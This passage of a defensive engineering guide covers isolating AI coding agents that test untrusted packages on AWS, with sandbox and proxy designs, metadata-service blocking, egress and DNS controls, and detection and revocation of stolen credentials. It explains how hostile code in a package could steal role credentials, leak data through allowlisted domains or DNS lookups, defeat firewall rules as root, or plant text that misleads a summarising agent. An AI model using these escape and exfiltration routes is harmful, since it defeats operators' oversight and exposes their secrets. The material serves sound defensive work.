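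An engineer who needs the role for one trusted program can instead use the machine's own firewall. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* gives rules that let one user account contact the service and block all others. This only helps if the agent's commands run under a different account from the trusted program, because a rule that allows the agent's account also allows every test the agent runs.

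Root access defeats this method, because root can delete the rule or switch to the permitted account. On the standard Amazon Linux and Ubuntu images, the default login account can become root without a password, so an agent started from that account, or any test the agent runs, can remove the rule. The rule also disappears when the machine restarts unless someone makes it permanent, and a rule that covers only the service's IPv4 address misses its IPv6 address on instances where that is turned on.

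For containers, the rule can go on the host and block metadata requests from Docker's virtual network. A hop limit of 1 has a similar effect if the instance also requires version 2 of the metadata service. Root inside an ordinary container can't change either setting, but root can get around both if the container shares the host's network, runs in privileged mode or can control Docker. Both settings also break software in the container that legitimately needs the instance's role.

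| Measure | What it breaks | When root access defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the service | Anything that uses the instance's role or metadata | Not on the instance alone, only with AWS permission to turn it back on |
| Block it for a user account | Other accounts' legitimate use of the role | Root on the instance can remove the rule |
| Block it for containers | Containers that need the instance's role | Root on the host, or in a container that can control the host or its network |
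| Require version 2 with a hop limit of 1 | Software that uses version 1, and bridged containers that need the role | Same as above, and it never stops programs on the host |

None of these measures protects a key in an environment variable or a file.

### The same problem on build machines

Build servers had this problem before coding agents did. A build server downloads a project, compiles it and runs its tests, often on an EC2 instance with a role. Buildkite, which sells software for running builds, warns in *Securing your setup* that builds on such an instance can use its role even if the company has given each build narrower credentials. As with the optional session policy, a hostile test can ignore the narrow credentials and fetch the broad ones.

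One remedy in Buildkite's guide is to start the instance with a strong role for setup, then replace it with a weak one that has no permission to reverse the change. An engineer who copies this should make sure no credentials for the strong role remain on the machine, because AWS accepts them until they expire.

Buildkite also suggests starting a new instance for each job and deleting it afterwards. A typical Linux instance takes about a minute to start, but the bigger drawback is losing the machine's cache of downloaded and prebuilt files. Companies that can afford it can keep a pool of clean machines waiting. Buildkite uses that method for its own open-source projects, where anybody might submit hostile code.

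That advice applies to agents almost unchanged. But a build often needs no credentials once its files are in place, whereas an agent has to call its model at every step.

### Keys outside the sandbox

An agent needs credentials to use a model, and often a token to fetch code. If the agent runs inside the boundary with these credentials, a hostile test running there can get them too. OpenAI warns that if the user turns off Codex's own sandbox in a container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. It says to use this setup only with trusted repositories.

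The usual way to keep the model API key out of the sandbox is to route requests through a proxy outside it. The agent sends each request without the key. The proxy checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request, then passes the reply back. A program inside the sandbox therefore can't find the key in any file or environment variable there.

A proxy can easily add a key to model calls, because Claude Code has a setting that sends them to the proxy in readable form. Requests to other services are usually encrypted from end to end, so the proxy has to decrypt them to add a key and then encrypt them again. This requires installing the proxy's certificate on the agent's machine. Some programs also ignore proxy settings, so they fail unless the network redirects their traffic. Anthropic suggests avoiding these problems with a narrow tool, such as one that accepts Git commands from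 the agent and runs them outside the sandbox with the token.

A proxy can't just attach an AWS secret key to a request, because the sender uses the key to sign the request. Claude Code's sandbox can replace the AWS keys in a command's environment variables with a placeholder. The command signs its request with the placeholder, and the proxy recognises the placeholder and signs the request again with the real keys. This doesn't work for streaming uploads or presigned links, and it relies on a decryption feature that Anthropic still calls experimental. It covers only the credentials that the user lists, so the engineer has to block the role's credentials separately.

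A proxy hides a key but still lets programs use it. A hostile test can send its own requests through the same proxy, which will add the key to those as well. If the key grants write access to a repository, the test can write to that repository. The proxy does prevent the attacker from copying the key and using it later from another computer.

The proxy therefore needs to restrict what it does on the agent's behalf. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design for its Agentic Workflows, which run agents on GitHub's build machines. The agent has its own container, one proxy holds the model key, and a separate gateway holds the GitHub token. The agent can read from GitHub, but the system holds back its proposed changes until the agent has finished. The system then checks that the workflow permits that kind of change, applies a limit such as three pull requests per run, and removes web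 addresses and secrets from the text. GitHub added this stage because an agent without keys can still flood a project with pointless issues and pull requests, or add objectionable links to them.

A coding agent needs the compilers and scripts on the host, and GitHub says that packing them all into the container would have meant duplicating the setup and opening more of the network. GitHub instead gives the container a read-only view of the host's disk with selected folders blanked out. The agent could still read a secret in any other folder. GitHub says the design also depends on the host's kernel and container software being trustworthy.

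If a key has to stay inside the environment, it can be one with very limited permissions. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, when developers host Codex's working environment, code in that environment can read its key. That key can only connect the environment to OpenAI's service, and the developer keeps the more powerful application key elsewhere.

### Removing secrets before the agent starts

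OpenAI's hosted version of Codex first runs a setup script with internet access and any secrets the user has configured. It then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access before starting the agent.

This protects the secrets from everything the agent does later, but untrusted code often first runs during setup. If the setup script installs the project's dependencies, their install scripts can run while the secrets are present and the machine has internet access. It is safer to use the secrets only to download files and to install the dependencies in the offline phase. A setup script can also write a secret to disk, where it would remain after the system removes the original.

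According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, environment variables stay available for the whole task, unlike secrets. If a user stores an AWS key as an environment variable, the agent and any test can read it. Codex also keeps a prepared container for up to 12 hours, and business users of the same environment share it, so a dependency that tampers with the container during setup could affect a colleague's later task.

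GitHub's hosted coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, can't read the secrets that a project stores for its ordinary build workflows. But if an administrator adds a secret for agents, the agent receives it as an environment variable while it works, according to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*. GitHub hides the value in session logs, but a test can still read it. Secrets with a special prefix go only to MCP servers.

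The table compares the products' documented defaults as of late 2026.

| Product | Credentials within reach of a hostile test | Network access for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Whatever the account can read | Whatever the account can reach, unless the user turns on the sandbox |
| Claude Code cloud session | A limited repository credential, while the full GitHub token stays outside | A default list of permitted sites |
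| Codex on the user's machine | Whatever the sandbox lets it read | None |
| Codex cloud | Environment variables, but not secrets | None after setup |
| Copilot cloud agent | Secrets added for agents, and a token limited to one repository | Package registries and similar sites |

Anthropic runs each cloud session in its own virtual machine. GitHub provides a fresh machine for each run of its cloud agent and recommends single-use machines to customers who supply their own.

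### Egress control

Egress control makes it hard for a hostile program to send out a key or a private file, but the program can still misuse AWS from the instance if AWS is reachable.

Agents need some outside services, so engineers write a list of permitted sites. The list often includes services where anyone can open an account. If it allows github.com so that the agent can fetch code, a hostile test can upload data to the attacker's GitHub repository. If it allows S3, the test can upload data to the attacker's bucket. On AWS, a policy on the VPC endpoint can limit S3 traffic to the company's buckets, which a list of site names can't do.

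OpenAI's *Agent internet access* includes a preset allowlist of about 70 domains for Codex cloud, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. According to PromptArmor, an AI security company, researchers have demonstrated ways to get data out through domains on that list, and the methods still work. OpenAI lets users limit requests to types that normally only fetch a page, which blocks ordinary uploads. But a program can still put data in the address of the page it requests, where the site's owner can read it.

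If a filter checks only the name of a site, a program may be able to use a permitted name to reach a different site. Anthropic warns of this weakness in Claude Code's proxy, which normally relies on the name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. The built-in firewall for Copilot cloud agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps, and GitHub says that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

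Name lookups can also carry data. Before a program contacts a site, it asks a DNS resolver for the site's numeric address. If the resolver doesn't know the address, it asks the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain runs that server and sees every name looked up under it, so a program can leak data by including it in the name. The resolver forwards the lookup even if the firewall would have blocked a direct connection to the attacker's server.

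Blocking all other traffic doesn't close this route on AWS, because the firewall rules around an instance don't filter DNS lookups sent to Amazon's own resolver. A customer can use a separate service, Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, to allow lookups of only certain names. If the instance only needs to contact a proxy at a known private address, it can do without lookups altogether.

### AgentCore as a test case

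AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs submitted code in a Firecracker microVM. A customer can attach an IAM role to the interpreter so that the code can use AWS.

Code inside the microVM can get the attached role's credentials from a metadata service much like EC2's. Sonrai Security, a cloud security company, reported in *Sandboxed to Compromised* that this was also true in "sandbox" mode, which AWS had described as completely isolated from outside networks. The network restriction stopped code inside the microVM from reaching most AWS services, but anyone who could submit code to the interpreter could read the credentials in its output and use them elsewhere with all the role's permissions.

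AWS told Sonrai Security that this was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for giving the role suitable permissions. It then published *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM" can obtain the credentials in any network mode. The warning is accurate, but a customer who chose a mode called sandbox could easily have assumed that it blocked access to the credentials.

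The network restriction also had a gap. In September 2025, BeyondTrust reported that code in sandbox mode could still look up public DNS names, and it later showed that this was enough to control the sandbox from outside and copy out files that the role could read. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), AWS released a fix in November 2025 and withdrew it the same month. In December, AWS decided to change the documentation instead, explaining that the code needs DNS lookups to reach S3. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the gap in April.

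The next two flaws were in a function in AWS's software library for AgentCore that installs packages in the interpreter. A specially written package name could make the function run other commands. AWS fixed the first flaw in version 1.6.1, according to its June bulletin *CVE-2026-12530* (2026). BeyondTrust then found a way around the new check, and AWS's July bulletin, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), lists version 1.18.1 as the fix.

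*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the microVM's isolation held in these two cases. An attacker could get credentials only if hostile input reached the installation function, the library was out of date, and the interpreter had an IAM role. That input could come from a dependency file in an untrusted repository, which an agent would read when checking packages. AWS advises against passing model-generated package names to the function.

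The third condition is the easiest to remove. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* notes that a role is optional for Code Interpreter and for AgentCore's browser. Without one, the microVM has no role credentials for the metadata service or a flaw in the library to expose. The two AgentCore services that run whole agents do require a role, so a company could run the agent in one of them and send untrusted code to an interpreter without a role. If that code needs something from AWS, Sonrai recommends a separate function that performs only a fixed operation.

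### A layout for the 200 packages

The engineer can combine these measures on ordinary EC2 instances, with one disposable instance per package. This setup also needs two trusted machines that never run a package's code: a coordinator that starts and deletes the disposable instances, and a proxy that holds the model credentials. Both belong to the separate AWS account that contains only this job.

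1. A trusted script downloads the 200 archives with the repository token, without unpacking them.
2. The coordinator starts a fresh instance with no role, in a private network with no route to the internet. Once the machine has started, the coordinator disables its metadata service. Its own role lets it start and delete instances, but not pass roles to them.
3. The instance can contact only the proxy. The proxy supplies that package's archive, forwards calls to one named model, and offers dependencies from a read-only copy of the package registry. It identifies each instance by its private address, so package 3 can't request package 57's archive or submit its report.
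4. The agent reads the package with Claude Code's bare mode or an equivalent, so that project settings can't start a program. It sends a first report, which the proxy stores and won't let anyone change.
5. The agent builds the package and runs its tests, then sends a second report. The engineer treats the second report with more suspicion, because a hostile test could have written it.
6. The coordinator deletes the instance when the agent finishes or the time limit expires.

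A hostile test can become root on its instance without gaining much. The instance has no role to steal, no other project on its disk and no route out except the proxy. The proxy can also count model calls, which IAM can't do. If it allows each package $2 of calls, 200 hostile packages could spend at most $400.

Starting a separate machine for each package adds little to the computing cost. If each package takes 30 minutes and a machine takes one minute to start and costs $0.20 an hour, the 200 machines cost about $21, and the starts account for less than $1 of that. The starts add more than three hours to the job if the machines run one after another, but only 20 minutes if ten run at a time. The agent also has to install each package's dependencies from scratch, which may take longer than the start. A disk image with the common compilers and libraries helps, as long as the engineer makes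 it from a machine that has never run any package's code.

Firecracker could start all 200 microVMs with a combined wait of about 25 seconds, but the engineer would have to run their shared host and block their access to its IAM role. Separate instances are less work for one overnight batch, though a company that checks thousands of packages a day might choose Firecracker.

Setting up and maintaining the proxy costs more than the machines do. It also makes some tests fail because they need to download something from the internet. The engineer can leave those results incomplete or allow specific sites for specific packages, but each exception gives a hostile test another possible route out of the machine.

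Having no network also affects what she learns. Malware that downloads its main program from the internet, as in the 0DIN demonstration, will fail to do so and may appear harmless. The attempted connection is still useful evidence if something outside the instance records it.

The proxy is now the most valuable target, since it holds the model credentials and handles input from every hostile package. It should therefore do as little as possible, and shouldn't unpack archives or interpret reports. Someone also has to read those reports. If the engineer gives all 200 to another agent to summarise, text planted in one package can reach that agent, which would be running outside the isolated machines and may have her credentials.

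A flaw in AWS's virtualisation could still let a program escape its instance, but an attacker who knew of one would probably not use it here. A false report that the repository is clean is much more likely, and isolation can't prevent that.

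## Can the theft be noticed and the credentials revoked?

If a hostile test gets a role's credentials, the engineer has to detect the theft in AWS's logs and then revoke the credentials. AWS provides tools for both, but its logs identify the role and not the package, and the standard way to revoke a role's credentials doesn't stop a program on the machine from collecting new ones.

### What CloudTrail records

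CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records the time, origin and result of each request it covers. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists what it records about the caller. For a request made with an instance role's credentials, this includes:

- the role and its account
- the session name, which for an instance role is the instance's ID
- the access key ID, and when AWS issued the credentials
- which version of the metadata service delivered them

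A July 2026 record in Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "UserIdentity Filtering" Feature in CloudTrail Network Activity Events* also has a field for the instance that received the credentials. It has no field for the program that made the request or the repository that program came from, because every program on the instance can sign with the same key. If all 200 packages share an instance, a strange request at 3 a.m. can be traced only to that instance. A program left behind by package 3 may have made the request while the agent was testing package 57.

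If each package gets its own instance and the engineer keeps a list of which package is on which instance, the instance ID identifies the package. A credential broker can also identify the package in the session name, such as "package-057". That name is trustworthy only if trusted software chose it, because attackers can choose session names too. Morrow and colleagues found that the Qubole attacker picked names such as "quiam-enum", and in a scenario published by AWS, an intruder used "dev-migration-script" to pass for routine work. A broker can also set a source identity, a second label that nobody can change afterwards and that carries over if the session switches to another role.

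If the instances have no role and a proxy makes their AWS calls, CloudTrail attributes those calls to the proxy's role. The proxy then needs its own log of which instance made each request.

CloudTrail also leaves out S3 file reads by default. In the "dev-migration-script" scenario, it recorded nothing from the intruder's session during the 14 minutes between the first file listing and the first deletion. S3's separate access log, which customers have to turn on, recorded the intruder copying two files in that time. Similarly, AWS says CloudTrail records a Bedrock model call and its token counts, but the prompt and answer appear only in a separate log. If that log was off, the prompt and answer can't be recovered.

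### What GuardDuty detects

Amazon GuardDuty is AWS's threat detection service, which searches CloudTrail and other data for signs of an attack. It isn't on by default, as packetmischief.ca's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* points out. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* describes several alerts, called findings, that bear on stolen role credentials:

| Finding | Trigger | Default severity |
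|---|---|---|
| InstanceCredentialExfiltration.OutsideAWS | Use of an instance's credentials from outside AWS | High |
| InstanceCredentialExfiltration.InsideAWS | Use of them from a different AWS account | High, or medium if the account is affiliated |
| ResourceCredentialExfiltration | The same for ECS tasks, and for Lambda credentials used outside AWS | High, or medium as above |
| AnomalousBehavior (several findings) | A request that a machine learning model rates as unusual for that identity | Low to high |

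In July 2026, Amazon GuardDuty began detecting misuse of credentials leaked from ECS tasks. Usuda (2026), in *[Update] Amazon GuardDuty Can Now Detect Misuse of Leaked Amazon ECS Credentials*, took credentials from a task and used them to make two requests from outside AWS, and GuardDuty reported it. An AI investigation feature, then in preview, took six minutes to determine that both requests had failed.

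The two instance findings depend on where a request comes from, so they don't detect a hostile program that uses the credentials on the agent's own machine or on a second machine in the same account. If a thief in another account sends requests through a VPC endpoint, GuardDuty can detect this only for some AWS services.

If requests keep coming from the same outside host, GuardDuty starts to treat them as expected and stops reporting them, so an engineer who ignores the first alert may not get another. The engineer may be tempted to dismiss that alert as a false alarm, because a company that routes its traffic through its own data centre can trigger the same finding.

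A broker may weaken this protection. AWS describes the instance findings as covering credentials that EC2 delivered, but a broker's credentials come directly from STS. A thief who uses the broker's credentials elsewhere probably won't trigger the findings, so location conditions in the session policy matter more.

GuardDuty can also send alerts when system settings, login settings or logs change on the machine itself, as AWS announced in *Amazon GuardDuty adds sensitive file modification threat detections* (2026). These alerts could expose a hostile test that tries to persist on the instance, but a program can collect credentials without changing any of those files.

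### What a narrow role adds

With the careless policy, a hostile test can request the customer database password and get it. CloudTrail records one more successful request by a role that is allowed to read secrets, and GuardDuty's model may or may not flag it as unusual. The corrected role can only fetch packages, store reports and call one model, so AWS refuses the request for the password and CloudTrail records the refusal. The engineer can set an alarm for every refusal and for every kind of request the job doesn't need.

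In another scenario from AWS, the first sign of an intruder with an instance's credentials was a denied attempt to create a user at 15:53:49. An alarm on that denial would have given the company 92 minutes to act before the intruder first called a Bedrock model at 17:25:48. The role didn't need access to Bedrock, and narrower permissions would have blocked that call too.

A refusal doesn't prove an attack. A harmless package may try to contact S3 during its tests, and an agent may guess wrong. The alarm can also miss an attack, because CloudTrail doesn't record refused S3 file reads unless the engineer has turned on logging for file access.

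The alarm should include GetCallerIdentity, a request that returns the identity behind the caller's credentials and that AWS never refuses for lack of permission. The Qubole attacker used it to test keys, and the engineer's agent doesn't need it to check a package.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy is a working access key that belongs to an IAM user with no permissions and is left where an intruder is likely to look. No legitimate program needs the key, so any use of it is suspicious. Attackers tend to test keys quickly. The thief who took 53 decoys did so, and the Qubole attacker checked keys from several accounts in bursts lasting seconds.

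The engineer can store the decoy in the credentials file under a profile name that no program uses. If she put it in the default position, AWS's libraries would use it instead of the role's credentials, and the agent's own requests would fail.

If each package's instance had a different decoy, she would also know which package to investigate. On a shared machine she couldn't tell, because any package's program could take all the decoys. A decoy doesn't catch a program that goes straight to the metadata service. If the instance has no route to AWS, the alarm can go off only after the key has left the machine, so an alarm means the isolation has failed.

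### The gaps in AgentCore's logs

A company that runs agents on Bedrock AgentCore has fewer logs to check by default. BeyondTrust found that CloudTrail recorded the creation of AgentCore resources but not the calls that run commands, submit code or control a browser. Customers have to turn on logging for those calls. CloudTrail then records who made each call, when, from where and to which resource, but not the command or code itself.

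| AgentCore service | Where the submitted commands or code appear |
|---|---|
| Runtime and Harness, which run whole agents | A log that AWS creates automatically |
| Code Interpreter | A separate log that the customer has to set up |
| Custom Browser | Nowhere, because AWS supplies only session details |

BeyondTrust recommends an alert for submitted commands that contain the metadata service's address. This would catch an outsider who submits such a command. But if an agent submits a routine command to run a package's tests, the log contains only that command, not what the tests do.

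The Code Interpreter log also includes the output. If the code prints the role's credentials, anyone who can read the log can use them until they expire, so the company should restrict access to the log.

### How revocation works

Temporary credentials "cannot be revoked" once AWS has issued them, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. But AWS checks the role's permissions at every request, so a company can make the credentials useless by changing the policy. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that does this:

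1. An administrator opens the role and chooses to revoke its active sessions.
2. AWS adds a policy to the role that denies every action if the credentials are older than a cutoff time.
3. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future, to catch credentials issued while the policy is still spreading through its systems.

In short, AWS refuses a request if

time the credentials were issued < time of revocation + about 30 seconds

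This affects everyone who uses the role, including the agent. It does not affect an IAM user's permanent keys, which the engineer has to disable separately. She can tell permanent keys from temporary ones in the log because permanent key IDs begin with AKIA and temporary key IDs begin with ASIA (AWS, 2026).

Suppose the instance received credentials at 1 a.m. that expire at 7 a.m., and the engineer revokes the role's sessions at 3 a.m. The thief's copy stops working. Mogull (2023), in *Containing Compromised EC2 Credentials Without (Hopefully) Breaking Things*, found that the metadata service keeps supplying the revoked credentials until they expire, so the agent's requests also fail for almost four hours. Shortly before 7 a.m., the service delivers new credentials. These work because they were issued after the revocation, and a hostile program still on the machine can collect them.

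If the engineer gives the instance a new role to get the agent working again, the program can collect that role's credentials even sooner. Removing the role from the instance profile doesn't help by itself, because the credentials already on the instance keep working.

Denying the instance's session by name is better. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* shows a policy that matches a role's ID and session name. For an instance role, the session name is always the instance ID, so the policy also blocks credentials that the instance receives later. Other instances with the same role can keep working. If the thief has already switched to a second role, that role needs its own deny policy, which can match the source identity if the broker set one.

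If only this job uses the role, the engineer can deny the role all actions. Mogull warns that this breaks legitimate applications, but the engineer can restart an overnight batch job. The denial should be explicit, in case a bucket policy also grants the role access.

### The order of response

The engineer should respond in this order:

1. **Cut off the machine.** AWS's *Remediating a potentially compromised Amazon EC2 instance* recommends a restrictive security group, but existing connections survive the change, and security groups can't block the metadata service. Stopping the instance ends both problems and normally keeps its disk for investigators. If a broker supplies the credentials, it has to stop issuing them to that instance.
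2. **Deny the old sessions.** The thief may have copied the credentials to another computer, where they still work.
3. **Replace every other exposed secret.** This covers keys on the machine and any secret the role could read. If she did this first, the hostile program could read the replacements.
4. **Search for new identities and resources.** She should look in every region for new users, roles, access keys, policies and instances. If she finds an identity that could read the replaced secrets, she has to replace them again.
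5. **Rebuild.** She starts new machines from a clean image and checks the packages again. Otherwise, an attacker who had created a user could tamper with the new machines too.

A script should carry out the first two steps together, because the attacker can keep using copied credentials while the responder deals with the machine. If file-access logging was off, the responder has to assume that the attacker copied every file the role could read.

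### Whether the response is fast enough

According to the training workshop *Respond to IAM Role credential exfiltration*, GuardDuty's finding can take up to 30 minutes to appear. If it takes that long, the AI investigation takes six minutes as in Usuda's test, and the new policy takes three minutes to work, the stolen credentials would remain usable for 39 minutes. The AI agent described by Faisal took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. At that rate, it would take about 290 actions in 39 minutes.

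Other attackers have needed even less time. The attacker in Mitiga's case took under two minutes, and the burst of calls that Elastic Security Labs recorded lasted a seventh of a second.

A script can automatically stop the instance and block further requests from its session at the first refused request or use of a decoy. This is particularly helpful when each package has its own instance, because after a false alarm the engineer only has to rerun one half-hour check, which costs about ten cents. On a shared machine, the script would stop the whole batch, so she would be more likely to disable it.

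Even an automated response starts only after the attacker's first requests, so the engineer designing the role should assume that an attacker will use every permission at least once before anyone can react.
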